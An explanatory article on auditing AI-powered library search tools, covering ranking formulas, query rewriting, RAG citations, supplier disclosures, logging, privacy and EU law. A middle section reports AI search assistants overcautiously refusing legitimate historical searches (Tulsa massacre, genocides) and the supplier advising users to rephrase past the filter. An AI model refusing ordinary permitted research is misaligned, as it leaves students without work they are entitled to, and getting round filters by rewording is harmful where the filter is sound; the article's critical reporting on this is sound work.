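# Explanation and human review in AI-based search and recommendation

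## How an AI search result is produced and what can be inspected

Libraries, bibliographic databases and web search services use machine learning to interpret queries, rank documents, write answers and recommend further reading. Machine learning software derives its behaviour from example data instead of hand-written rules. Most library users encounter machine learning through a discovery system, the software behind a library's main search box. Common discovery systems include Primo, Summon and EBSCO Discovery Service. The system's supplier, not the library, controls most of how it works.

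People outside the supplier can check a system's output in two ways. One is explanation, which is any information given to a person about why the system produced a particular output, from a highlighted word to a full account of a score. The other is human review, in which a person judges the output itself. Either can form part of an audit, which is a documented, repeatable check of a system's outputs or workings against a stated standard. For example, a librarian who looks at ten results and finds them poor has carried out an audit only if she records the query, the date, her standard of relevance and her verdict on each result, so that a colleague can repeat the check.

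In an invented example, a student types *school library closures* into a discovery system. All the documents and figures attached to this query are also invented.

### From the query to the page of results

Many systems start by rewriting the query. A large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it) turns the student's three words into a Boolean query, which joins search terms with AND, OR and NOT. The result might be *("school library" OR "media center") AND (closures OR cuts OR defunding)*. In *The Horseless Carriage of AI Search*, Aaron Tay, a librarian who tests such tools, lists Scopus AI, Web of Science Research Assistant, Primo Research Assistant and EBSCOhost Natural Language Search among the products that work this way in whole or in part. He finds some of the added synonyms too broad and a few plainly wrong. Each weak synonym adds more marginal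 documents to the results, as "media center" could by matching documents about broadcasters.

Strict Boolean search returns only documents that satisfy the query and treats them all as equally relevant until a ranking step orders them. Lexical ranking orders documents by the query words they contain, and BM25 is the standard formula for it. Some search engines also use BM25 to fetch documents, so a document that lacks one query word ranks lower instead of being excluded. To tell the two designs apart quickly from outside the system, Tay suggests adding a made-up word to the query. A strict Boolean search for *school library closures zxqv* returns nothing. A system that fetches by BM25 still returns results, but so does one that matches on meaning.

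Dense retrieval matches on meaning by finding documents whose numerical representations are close to that of the query, whether or not they share words with it. For example, a search for "closures" can return a report that uses "shut" instead.

A reranker then reorders the documents found by the first search, using a slower and more accurate model. It processes only the top results, and the number varies by system. According to Tay, PubMed reranks the top 500, while Primo Research Assistant generates ten Boolean variants of the query, takes the top thirty records and reorders those by their numerical representations. Primo would therefore not rerank a good report in thirty-first place, however accurate its model is.

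Primo Research Assistant sends the top five records to a language model, which writes a short answer from them. Having a language model write an answer from documents that a search has just retrieved is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It appeals to libraries because the answer can point to its sources. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of RAG systems, counts this transparency among their core promises, but adds that they remain opaque when retrieval fails or when the model overrides the retrieved documents.

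The student may also see a list of recommended items beside the answer. The software can build this list from similarities between documents, citations between them, or what other readers opened after viewing the same record. The student's search terms may therefore have no effect on the list, and an explanation of the search ranking will not cover the recommendations.

### Reading a score

BM25 adds up one contribution for each query word:

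contribution = w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length in the collection. The constants k and b are commonly 1.2 and 0.75. The weight w is higher for rarer words. For a word that occurs in n of the collection's N documents, w is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a document of average length, the weight is multiplied by 1 for one occurrence, 1.375 for two and 1.57 for three, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2.

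If a collection has a million records, and "school" occurs in 100,000 of them, "library" in 50,000 and "closures" in 2,000, the words' weights are 2.30, 3.00 and 6.21. Article A and Report B are both of average length, but Report B uses "shut" more often than "closures".

| Invented example | "school" | "library" | "closures" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A (3, 2 and 1 occurrences) | 3.62 | 4.12 | 6.21 | 13.95 |
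| Report B (3, 3 and 0 occurrences) | 3.62 | 4.71 | 0 | 8.33 |

Each row is a feature attribution, an explanation that divides a score among the words or other inputs that produced it. The table also provides a counterfactual explanation, a description of a small change to the input that would have changed the output. If Report B had used the word "closures" once, it would have scored 14.54 and ranked above Article A. Anyone with the counts and constants can recalculate the scores.

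Few people know in detail how a working discovery system ranks its results. Tay cites the documentation for the Ex Libris index behind Primo, which describes a "continuously tuned, proprietary" mix of ranking factors. He doubts that many librarians who use Primo could explain it in detail. They can, however, look for the matching words in a record and get a rough idea of why it appeared near the top.

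A neural model, which passes numbers through many layers of learned arithmetic, does not allow even that rough check. *FootprintRAG* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool for exploring scientific papers that turns each passage into a list of 384 numbers. A common way to compare a passage with a query is to multiply their two lists number by number and add up the products. This sum is as exact as the BM25 sum, and a supplier could print all 384 products. But each number depends on the whole passage, and none stands for "closures" or any other word, so a librarian who learned that the 217th product had contributed 0.03 could not judge whether it should have. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) notes that an attribution over hundreds of dimensions is hard to interpret even when the dimensions are ordinary words.

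The most accurate rerankers are even harder to interpret because they process the query and the document together, but their accuracy gives suppliers a reason to use them. *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) compared BM25 with a neural reranker that reordered the 1,000 passages BM25 had found. The reranker scored higher on all three measures of ranking quality, with 69.33 against BM25's 49.59 on one of them.

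Researchers with full access to a model can recover some of its logic. In *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025) examined the internal workings of one small reranker and found components that behave like parts of BM25. Some compute a "soft" count of query words, which includes words of similar meaning, and reduce the effects of repetition and document length. Another part of the model stores how rare each word is. The analysis required specialists and access to the model's internal parameters, and it covers only one model. Methods that explain a ranking without such access give estimates, whose quality must be tested separately.

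### Which records could exist, and who sees them

An auditor who reviews a search a week later depends on what the system stored. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) treats each retrieval response as a snapshot of evidence: the query and its rewritten form, the identifiers of the documents and passages, the scores, and the source details. For production use, it adds the index version, the time, the caller, and which evidence the later steps selected or ignored. The table applies this idea to the student's search. Its last column describes the usual case, though products vary.

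| Stage | Possible record | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | Original and rewritten query, model version, time | User and librarian, if the interface displays the rewritten query; supplier |
| Lexical ranking | Word counts, weights, scores, index version | User and librarian see matching words; supplier sees the rest |
| Dense retrieval | Numerical representations, similarity scores, model version | Supplier |
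| Reranking | Order before and after, documents dropped | User and librarian see the final order; supplier sees the rest |
| Written answer | Passages supplied to the model, instructions, answer, citations | User and librarian see the answer and citations; supplier sees the rest |
| Recommendations | Starting item, signals used, candidates rejected | User and librarian see the list and sometimes a stated reason; supplier sees the rest |

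The librarian can inspect little more than the student can. If the supplier rents a language model from another company, even the supplier can log only the model's inputs and outputs, not the processing in between.

A rewritten query is worth storing because repeating the search may produce a different one. When Tay repeated searches in his tests, the Boolean query changed about one time in five in Web of Science Research Assistant and Primo Research Assistant, and nearly half the time in Scopus AI.

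Before building FootprintRAG, Liu and colleagues asked eight researchers which of these intermediate results they would want to inspect. The interviewees complained that tools hide how they rewrite queries, so users cannot judge whether the search narrowed too early. They found citations useful but insufficient, because a citation added to a finished text does not show which candidates the system excluded. They wanted a short list of excluded documents worth a second look, not every discarded one. Eight people who review literature professionally are a narrow sample, and a student writing an essay may want to inspect much less.

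### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reports what caused the output, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. The BM25 table is faithful because the numbers in it are the score. By contrast, a language model might use Article A's abstract to write "Recommended because it discusses rural pupils" after the ranking is complete. That line may be true of the article, but it played no part in the ranking, and the student can't tell this from the screen.

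*Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (2021) defines faithfulness as the degree to which an interpretation accurately represents the model's reasoning. In its test, people judged relevance for 30 queries using sentences that a ranker had selected from each document as its explanation. Their judgments were accurate, which is good evidence that the sentences can stand in for the document when a person reads them, but does not by itself establish which words affected the score. Anand and colleagues describe a more direct measure, which they call fidelity. It is the extent to which a second prediction, made for instance from only the words that the explanation names, agrees with the original.

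An outsider's access to a system determines what they can measure. White-box methods need the model's parameters, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Anand and colleagues divide black-box methods into those that need each document's score and those that need only the order of the list, and they find that most published work assumes the scores are available. Library interfaces typically show only the order.

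A source cited in an AI-written answer may not have influenced the sentence it follows. *ProvenAI* (2026) distinguishes the documents a search retrieved, the documents the answer cites and the documents that influenced the answer. It estimates influence by removing one document at a time and checking whether the answer changes. A reader can open a cited source to check whether it supports the sentence, but this doesn't show whether the source influenced it.

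### Three questions an audit may ask

A faithful explanation answers the question *Why this result?* by giving the cause. To answer *Is it right?*, someone has to compare the output with a source or a standard to check whether the document is relevant or the statement is true. *What is missing?* is a question about documents that don't appear on the screen.

An answer to one of these questions can easily be mistaken for an answer to another. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), on legal search, considers a system that displays which retrieved passages most influenced its answer. A lawyer may learn something about the system from this display but still be unable to check whether the answer has a proper legal basis. Similarly, a faithful explanation might show the student that the sentence "two hundred school libraries closed last year" came from Report B. If Report B dates from 2012,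 the sentence is wrong even though the explanation correctly identifies its source.

Precision is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that are retrieved. If six of the student's ten results are relevant, precision is 60 percent, which the librarian can work out from the results page. If the collection holds forty such documents, recall is 15 percent, but the other 34 relevant documents are not on the page, so somebody must find them by other means.

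Galbreath and colleagues found this difference in a 2025 evaluation that Tay discusses. Primo Research Assistant returned relevant sources 46.3 percent of the time and searches by instruction librarians did so 45.6 percent of the time, so their precision was nearly equal. But only 7.21 percent of the assistant's citations matched the librarians' results, so each missed most of what the other found. Tay suspects that the queries were easy, with many relevant documents. He also cautions that the tool was in beta and lacked content from several major providers, and that the study judged five of the tool's items against ten from the ordinary search.

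A missing document may have been lost at either of two stages, which need different checks. The first search may have found the document and the reranker discarded it. Liu and colleagues keep such documents in a separate pool that a person can look through. Or the first search may never have found the document, in which case no log of retrieved documents will contain it and only an independent search can find it.

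### When a person can act

Librarians can run a fixed set of queries on a trial version and refuse or delay its release. Faults they catch at this point don't reach users, but they can only test queries they thought of.

The person asking the question can intervene during the search. The student might delete "media center" from the rewritten query and run it again. In FootprintRAG, a researcher removes weak passages and adds overlooked ones before the language model writes anything. Such arrangements are called human-in-the-loop because a person's judgement can change an output, or the system itself, while the system is in use. Having a person involved helps little if they never exercise that judgement. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, is a constant risk, and it affects professional reviewers too.

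After searches have been run, a librarian can examine a sample of them or follow up a complaint. A random sample lets the librarian estimate how often the system fails. A complaint provides a single case, often an informative one, but only when a user notices something wrong, and users seldom notice that a document is missing from the results. Michael Ridley observed in an article for the Association of Research Libraries (2019) that auditing usually happens at this late stage. He added that auditors could also examine design specifications, finished code or a running model, provided that they have the expertise, an agreed standard and a system open to inspection.

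### The library case for explanation

That 2019 article made the case to research libraries for explainable AI, the field that develops ways to make such systems understandable to people. Ridley argued that a library that acquires algorithmic tools without insisting on explanation unknowingly delegates its work. He sorted explanations into proofs, which trace every step and suit only rule-based systems; validations, which test a system against evidence; and authorizations, in which a third party certifies, regulates or audits the system. Ridley (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, asked libraries to use proofs and validations themselves and asked suppliers to make them available for inspection. He also stressed that developers want to know about performance, while lay users want grounds for trust and someone to hold accountable.

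Ridley's later articles focus more on the user. *The Explainability Imperative* (2024) warned that some explanations from AI systems are really justifications, and called for explanations that people can act on and contest. *Explainable AI* (April 2025) urged librarians to become "explainability activists" who press suppliers through contracts and support regulation. *Lessons in AI literacy and explainability from Lucy and Ricky* (November 2025) presented this activism as a way to look out for one's community, alongside AI literacy, which protects the individual.

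Ridley reports a serious objection to requiring explanations from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who held that trust in a system should depend on its performance, since people cannot explain many of their own decisions either. Tay argues similarly that library users will reject a fully explainable search if its results are mediocre, and that librarians long ago accepted opaque ranking from Google and their own suppliers. These are reasons not to choose a worse search just because it is easier to understand. Auditing is still needed, because someone has to establish how well a search performs, and users' satisfaction is poor evidence of whether it missed documents.

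Information retrieval researchers discussed the same concern on 26 March 2026, at a workshop of the Conference on Human Information Interaction and Retrieval (CHIIR). Liu, Arguello and colleagues (2026), in *Report on CHIIR 2026 Workshop on Generative AI and Academic Search (GAI&AS)*, write that scholarly work depends on traceability, credibility and careful interpretation of evidence. Participants wanted systems to be open about process (which sources informed an output), purpose (what the user is trying to do) and performance (how confident the system is that a response is accurate and complete). These conclusions came from round-table discussion, not a trial. Participants said that methods for measuring such transparency still had to be developed, and named university libraries as partners for joint evaluations.

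## Getting the records and disclosures an audit needs

The supplier holds most of the evidence about how a search ran, so a library has to get that evidence before it can audit anything. The best time to ask is before signing or renewing a contract. The table lists eight items and, for each, a check that depends on it.

| Item | What to obtain | Check that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Dated list of what the tool searches and excludes | Finding out why a document is missing, since the index may never have held it |
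| Query | The query that ran after rewriting | Explaining a document's rank, since the matching words may not be the user's |
| Ranking method | The stages, the factors in each, and how many records each stage passes on | Telling a document that the first search missed from one that the reranker dropped |
| Models | Name and version of every model | Comparing error rates in answers or subject headings between two dates |
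| Filters | Search limits in force, and any safety filter with its settings | Counting missed documents, since a blocked search can look like an empty one |
| Change notices | Date and nature of each change to the items above | Knowing whether last year's audit still describes the product |
| Logs | Search records in a file that the library can download | Drawing a random sample of answers to check against their sources |
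| Test environment | A copy of the product that readers do not see | Trying difficult queries, or a supplier's repair, before release |

In *Testing AI Academic Search Engines*, Tay suggests that librarians find some of this information in the documentation, ask the supplier for more and work out a few details by light testing. The trade publication Information Today advises libraries to check that the documentation names the language models, the data sources and the type of RAG, and to ask where it does not. According to Wu and Navarro's *Reflections on the Adoption and Integration of AI Tools in Academic Libraries*, this work often falls to staff with little influence, who must explain and troubleshoot tools they may not have chosen while suppliers are still writing the documentation.

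### What one supplier discloses

Ex Libris, the Clarivate company that makes Primo and Summon, publishes a fair amount about its assistant. *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* names the language model (GPT-4.1 Mini), describes the steps from question to answer, and lists the content the assistant excludes: news, retracted documents, records with too little metadata, and everything from DataCite, Elsevier, JSTOR and Condé Nast, even where their content reaches the index through another company. Without this list, an auditor might blame the ranking for the absence of a JSTOR article that the assistant never searches.

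The list of excluded content also changes. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Summon Research Assistant* excluded the American Psychological Association (APA) as well. A guide from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) Library added both APA and Taylor & Francis to the exclusions for Primo. The Primo page that names GPT-4.1 Mini lists neither. The model changed too, since an earlier version of that page named GPT-4o mini. A library whose results shifted between two such versions could not tell whether the content or the model was responsible unless it had saved dated copies of the documentation. Readers are in a worse position, as CARLI's *Primo VE Research Assistant*, an evaluation by a consortium of Illinois academic libraries, found that the limits on content were not clear to users.

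Primo lets a user see the rewritten query, though not beside the answer. According to the University of Aberdeen's *AI-Powered Searching with Primo Research Assistant*, clicking "View more results" opens the ordinary Primo search with the new search strategy in the box. Tay's *Better AI Search Rubrics* proposes testing such displays by pasting the Boolean query into the conventional search and comparing the results. If they differ, either the system does not work as its supplier claims or the query describes only part of the process. But at Aberdeen the ordinary search also covers local collections, JSTOR and Elsevier, so the two lists will differ even when the displayed query is accurate. The auditor has to set aside the records that the assistant excludes before interpreting a mismatch. Reranking will also change the order, so only the presence of the assistant's sources in the longer list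 counts as confirmation.

The screen can also mislead users about search limits. Robinson, answering users' questions for Tarrant County College, explained that an early version of the assistant treated "peer-reviewed" as another keyword for ranking and did not remove any results. Ex Libris has since added limits by date, type and availability, but the University of Arkansas Libraries warned users that the peer-reviewed limit was still in development and not always reliable. An audit record should therefore list the limits the software applied, which may differ from those the user requested.

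### The searches that Summon and Primo refused

Libraries gave safety filters little attention until March 2025, when Ex Libris released Research Assistant for Summon. Within a week, librarians on a mailing list for Summon users reported that searches for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre" returned only an error message. Both phrases refer to a white mob's 1921 attack on Greenwood, a Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma.

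In *We Couldn't Generate an Answer for your Question*, Singley, who worked at a library serving high school students, describes switching on the assistant in Summon's preview environment, which users cannot see. Singley searched for contested topics there in March and April 2025, and thirteen more searches failed, including "Rwandan genocide", "Armenian genocide", "Gaza war", "lynching in the united states", "january 6" and "COVID-19".

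Some of the thirteen queries are weaker evidence of a filter than others. According to Ex Libris' guide to the Primo assistant, a query needs at least two words and ten characters, and a query below either minimum gets the same message, "We couldn't generate an answer for your question." If the same rule held in Summon that spring, "lynching", "covid", "COVID-19", "Gaza war" and "january 6" would have failed on length alone. The other eight were long enough, as were the two Tulsa searches. A tester can distinguish a filter from the length rule by padding each short query with neutral words and also running a harmless query of the same length.

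Ex Libris first replied that its AI service provider enforced safeguard policies that Primo and Summon did not control. It advised users to rephrase their searches and gave "tulsa black wall street" as one that worked. Librarians then asked who the provider was, what its policies were, which terms it blocked and whether libraries could have local control. According to Singley, they did not get a full answer.

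This left two possible causes: either the language model had been trained to decline such requests, or separate software was inspecting the text going into and out of the model. Tay at first suspected the model. In July 2025 he reported that the refusals came from Azure OpenAI, the Microsoft service through which companies run OpenAI's models. *Guardrails don't fit with scholarship*, a library blog post that quotes his explanation, reports that ProQuest One Business, EBSCO's Academic Search Complete, Scite and Microsoft's own Copilot Chat did not refuse such topics. ProQuest and Ex Libris both belong to Clarivate, so two products of one company behaved differently. The comparison cannot identify the filter, but it shows that the refusals depended on configuration and are not a necessary feature of AI search. Winona State University's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Research* lists the same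 diagnosis among the known issues of its Primo assistant.

The whole search failed because of where the filter sits. If the filter blocks the question before the language model has rewritten it, no query reaches the index, however many records on the topic the index holds. The University of Aberdeen warns its users that filtering can produce either no response at all or a page that still shows the top five results. The second result would fit a filter that blocked the written answer after the search had succeeded.

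The cause of some failures was unclear. Singley searched for the directors of *No Other Land*, a documentary by Palestinian and Israeli filmmakers, and got the error message for most of them and partial, inaccurate results for one. Singley could not tell whether a filter had interfered or the index held little about the film. Searching the ordinary Summon index for the same names would have helped show which explanation was right.

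By 8 September 2025, McKissock (2025) reported in *When AI Shadowbans Research* that a change to the filter settings had resolved the problem. Nine days later, the supplier, Clarivate, published its own account, *Guardrails for Responsible AI* (2025). It describes three places where a refusal can start: instructions that Clarivate writes for the model, the model provider's safety layer, and the cloud company's filter. Clarivate conceded that the settings it chose when it introduced its AI tools in May 2024 had proved too sensitive as use grew. It said it had adjusted them so that searches on genocide and civil rights history now returned results, while requests for instructions on building weapons stayed blocked.

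That statement gave librarians more information than they had in the spring, but it includes no thresholds, no list of test searches and no date for the change, so nobody outside the company can check how far the repair reaches. A library also can't assume that the repair will last. In *Updates to content filtering*, Jack (2025) suspected that an unannounced change to the Azure filter had altered his results, and asked on Microsoft's help forum for a history of changes. A volunteer moderator answered that no public changelog existed and that Microsoft did not always announce updates. The practical response is to keep Singley's list and rerun it every month and after every notice of a change.

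In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay is not yet sure how serious the problem is, and nobody has published a count of refused searches in ordinary use. Hidden blocks are older than language models. Publishers Weekly's *Library Futures Investigates Content Bans in Research Databases* reports that suppliers facing pressure over school databases had provided ways to block particular words, especially on health and race, and that a block on one word could apply to every student using a database.

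### What the error message should have told the user

The message students saw did not distinguish a forbidden topic from a badly formed question. Singley was nearly certain that a student who saw it would change topic without telling the library or the teacher. This prediction is based on experience, not measurement, but if it is right, complaints will greatly understate the number of refusals.

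Other records do not supply the missing information. Ex Libris says the assistant does not save unsupported questions, such as very short ones, in a user's search history. Its usage reports count searches, repeated searches, clicks on sources and thumbs-down votes. The published list of actions has no entry for refused or failed searches, so a librarian could read the reports every week and not notice them.

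The supplier's software probably had a better explanation available. EverWorker's *KB002*, a help page for an unrelated product, reproduces the error that Azure returns to a program when it blocks a request. The error names the content filter, states that the prompt triggered it, and gives a result for each category, such as hate speech or attempts to get round the model's rules. A supplier that receives this can pass on the substance:

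*We did not run your search. A safety filter operated by Microsoft Azure OpenAI blocked the question before the search began (category: violence). The library may still have material on this topic. Search the catalogue for the same words, or report this refusal under reference 4821.*

Ex Libris itself advised users to get past the block by rephrasing, so a supplier's claim that naming the category helps people evade the filter would be a weak objection in a library catalogue. The link to the ordinary search matters most, because it takes the student to the records without changing the topic. The software needs separate messages for a query that is too short, an empty result and a technical fault, each with its own code in the log.

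### Assessment frameworks and the Open Discovery Initiative

Suppliers describe their own products, but librarians have begun to build tools for comparing those products. Tay's *AI academic search needs better frameworks for understanding and evaluation* discusses three such tools that appeared within about a week of each other in spring 2026.

*A Snapshot of GenAI Tools for Research*, from HKUST Library in Hong Kong, catalogues more than 40 products. It records their data coverage, limitations, privacy policies and what AI does before, during and after the search. A librarian can use it to see that one product uses a language model only to write a Boolean query while another uses one to read dozens of papers, although both suppliers advertise "AI-powered" search. The library warns that entries may be wrong or out of date, and the catalogue can record little about a product whose supplier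 discloses nothing.

Carnegie Mellon University Libraries wrote a set of questions instead, grouped under retrieval, generation, output and usability. *Developing an assessment framework to support critical evaluation* (2026), the team's conference abstract, adds sustainability, on which the team is still collecting data. A team member wrote in a comment on Tay's article that the library had piloted the framework on its own subscriptions to decide whether to subscribe and which AI features to switch on, and that this led to some interesting exchanges with suppliers. It is the only one of the three with a reported use in purchasing, but the team has not yet published what those suppliers disclosed.

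Alfred Wallace's rubric at the University of North Dakota gives a tool a score. The rubric covers where the tool comes from (an established company, a start-up or a user's own build) and how its search works. The evaluator chooses a role, such as undergraduate or faculty researcher, which changes which criteria count most, and can also adjust the weights.

In *Better AI Search Rubrics*, Tay criticises total scores. Many frameworks give retrieval only 20 to 25 percent of the marks, so a tool that finds poor material can still pass because it exports citations well. He recommends gates, which are criteria a tool must pass before anyone scores the rest. Retrieval quality should be one, and a library may add privacy, accessibility or data retention.

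A library can also make some disclosures a condition of purchase, but if it required all eight items in the first table, it might find no product left to buy. Three of them cost a supplier little and protect readers directly: a current list of exclusions, a visible rewritten query and an honest notice of filtering. A library can reasonably refuse a product that lacks any one of these and negotiate over the other five.

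The closest thing to a common standard is the Open Discovery Initiative, a recommended practice that the National Information Standards Organization (NISO) in the United States published in 2014 and revised in 2020. Under the 2020 version, publishers should supply metadata and full text for indexing. Discovery suppliers should disclose what they index and how deeply, provide usage statistics, and not favour a publisher in ranking or links because of a business relationship. Organisations show conformance by completing and publishing a checklist about themselves.

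That covers the first item in the table well and part of the third. But NISO wrote the 2020 text before suppliers put language models into library search, and the text has no provisions on rewritten queries, model versions or safety filters. A supplier could fully conform to it and still have refused the search for the Tulsa massacre without explanation. The librarians' frameworks address language models but are not binding, so a library has to rely on its own contract for the newer items.

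A library that builds its own search avoids part of the problem. Stony Brook University Libraries' *About SEARCH AI* describes a tool, in beta since October 2025, that expands a user's question, selects filters and takes the user straight to results in the library's catalogue. The library controls the software that writes the query, so it can decide what to log. Tay's own small-scale PubMed search tool logs every step and decision, so detailed logging is clearly feasible for whoever runs the software.

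### Logs and readers' privacy

A log detailed enough for an audit can also reveal what a named person was reading about. The risk is higher with AI assistants than with an open catalogue because the assistants often require users to sign in. Primo Research Assistant requires sign-in by default. It also stores each user's last 200 searches unless the library or the user turns this off.

People can sometimes be identified from a search log even after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of user names, and reporters at *The New York Times* identified one of the searchers from her queries. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats a search as personal data whenever someone can link it to an identifiable person. It requires organisations to collect only the personal data their purpose needs and to keep it no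 longer than necessary. Information Today adds that no one should use library data containing patrons' information to train models.

Most audit questions can be answered without readers' searches. Singley found the blocked topics with queries that staff typed in a test environment, and a library can keep full records of such queries for as long as it likes. Staff queries cannot show how often readers meet a fault, but a daily count of refusals and errors by code, without the words of any query, would be enough to alert the library to a problem. If refusals rise, the library can ask the supplier for a short-lived sample of the queries behind them, stripped of user identifiers and exact times, and have one authorised person read it before it is deleted. The sample will miss some context, such as whether the same reader tried again in other words. A library should accept that loss, because recovering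 the context would mean following individuals through their searches.

### What the law requires

European law comes closest to a general duty to explain rankings. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, defines recommender systems broadly enough to include the ordering of search results. Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions. They must give at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance, along with any options users have to change the parameters. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU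 and the European Commission has designated it as such.

An ordinary library search tool probably falls outside both articles. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information at its users' request and disseminates it to the public. The supplier of a discovery index licenses or collects the records, and readers do not upload them, though one could argue that a publisher supplying records is a "user" in the Act's sense. A site where researchers post their own papers comes much closer to the definition. A discovery system also does not meet the Act's definition of a search engine, which in principle searches all websites. Google Search meets it, and the Commission designated it as very large in 2023. Small and micro enterprises are exempt from Article 27. Even where Article 27 applies, a general description in the terms and conditions would not give an auditor the query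 that ran or the version of the model.

The EU's AI Act covers more library products but requires little of their providers. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An assistant that takes questions and writes replies very likely falls under this rule, and a clear label would satisfy it. Article 50 also requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form, though they have extra time to comply for products already on the market. Neither rule requires providers to explain why a system gave a particular answer.

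Article 14 covers human oversight and applies only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard an output and stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses in education covers admissions, evaluating learning, choosing a suitable level of education and monitoring exams, but not library search. A legal research tool, such as one used in a court library, could be high-risk if its provider intends it to help judges research and interpret the law. The duties for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

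Article 53 requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give technical documentation to businesses that build products on those models. Clarivate can therefore demand information from its model provider, but the article doesn't give libraries that subscribe to Primo the same right to demand information from Clarivate. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* identifies wider gaps in the regulation of AI search and proposes ways to close them. Until legislators act, libraries have to write the eight items into their contracts, as Ridley has urged them to do for explainability generally.

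### A minimum record for one search

*How to Test AI Research Tools*, a teaching activity listed by the open research training network FORRT, includes a worksheet on which learners log test conditions, visible sources and access failures. The record below, in which every entry is invented, does the same for a librarian's test of the student's search for *school library closures*. Where the supplier withholds a fact, the librarian writes "not disclosed" and the date of the request, because a blank could also mean that she forgot to look.

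| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Number, date and time | 0147; 5 October 2026, 10:14 | Librarian |
| Purpose | Staff test, no reader's data | Librarian |
| Product | Discovery system, test environment, release 26.3 | Interface |
| Words typed | school library closures | Librarian |
| Query run | ("school library" OR "media center") AND (closures OR cuts OR defunding) | Interface |
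| Search limits | None requested, none applied | Interface |
| Content | Index of 4 October; copy of exclusion list saved 1 October | Supplier's documentation |
| Ranking method | Boolean search plus dense retrieval; top 30 records reranked; 10 shown | Supplier's documentation |
| Models | Query and answer: GPT-4.1 Mini; reranker: not disclosed, asked 5 October | Documentation; supplier |
| Safety filter | Did not block; settings not disclosed, asked 5 October | Log; supplier |
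| Results | Ten identifiers in order, with Article A first and Report B second | Exported log |
| Records dropped | Twenty identifiers, in a separate file | Exported log |
| Answer | Full text saved; "two hundred school libraries closed last year" cites Report B (2012) | Copy of screen |
| Outcome code | Answer given, no error | Exported log |
| Last change notice | 12 September: new index release | Supplier's email |
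| Judgement | Six of ten relevant under the library's written standard; cited sentence wrong, source out of date | Librarian, with initials |

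## Explaining why a document ranks where it does

A librarian who has saved the records of a search can try to find out why one document ranked above another. A document's rank depends on its own score and the scores of the other documents. The methods in the table all deal with a single search, but they differ in which of these scores they explain. The survey of explainable information retrieval by Anand and colleagues also covers ways to study a ranker as a whole, such as checking whether it follows accepted rules of good ranking.

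| Method | Access it needs | What a librarian can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Matched words: highlight the query words in each record | Results page | The record contains these words |
| Counterfactual: find a small change that moves the document | Search box, to change the query; test copy of the ranker, to change a document | This change moves the document, though others may too |
| Local surrogate: fit a simple formula to the ranker's behaviour around one result | Thousands of reruns on altered text, with a score or rank for each | These words probably matter most |
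| Shapley value: divide a score, or a measure of the order, among the words | The same, or a handful of reruns for a very short query | Each word accounts for this much of the chosen quantity |
| Readable ranker: use a model simple enough to follow | Supplier's choice of model, with its formula published | These inputs produced the score |
| Written reason: have a language model justify its ranking | Screen, to read the reason; edited reruns, to test it | The reason makes a claim about the document, which a person can check |

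### Matched words

Highlighting usually comes from separate software that looks for the query words after the ranking is complete. In a strict Boolean search, the highlighted words explain why the record is in the results. Under BM25, they show which words contributed to the score but not how much each contributed. In the earlier BM25 example, one occurrence of "closures" outweighed three of "school", yet "school" would be highlighted three times and "closures" once.

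With dense retrieval or a neural reranker, a highlighted word may have had no effect on a record's rank, and an unhighlighted word such as "shut" may have decided it. A librarian has reason to suspect this when a record near the top has no highlights, or when records with the same highlights appear at opposite ends of the list.

### Changing the query or the document

*Counterfactual Editing for Search Result Explanation* (2023) separates two kinds of counterfactual explanation, one that changes the query and one that changes the document. It recommends the first kind for web search, because users can type another query but can't edit the documents.

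A librarian can test how each word in a query affects a document's rank without special access. She first runs the unchanged query several times and notes how much the document's rank varies, since the assistant may rewrite the query differently each time. She then removes one word at a time and records the new rank and the rewritten query. She attributes a change in rank to the missing word only if the change is larger than the variation between identical runs.

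Testing how edits to a document change its rank requires a ranker that accepts edited text. *CREDENCE* (2023) describes a demonstration tool that looks for the fewest sentences whose removal would push a document out of the top ten. In its example, removing the two sentences that mentioned "covid" and "outbreak" from a fake news article lowered the article to eleventh place. The tool can also search for queries that would rank the same article higher.

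A counterfactual explanation shows exactly how a tested change affects a document's rank, but not how much weight each factor carries. Several equally small changes may have the same effect, so a tool that displays only one can make it look like the sole cause.

### Local surrogate models

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) estimates weights for many words at once. It makes thousands of copies of a document, removes a random selection of words from each, and has the ranker score every copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts those scores, with the copies closest to the original counting most. Each word's weight in the sum is its attribution. The sum is called a surrogate because it stands in for the ranker, though only for this document and close variants of it.

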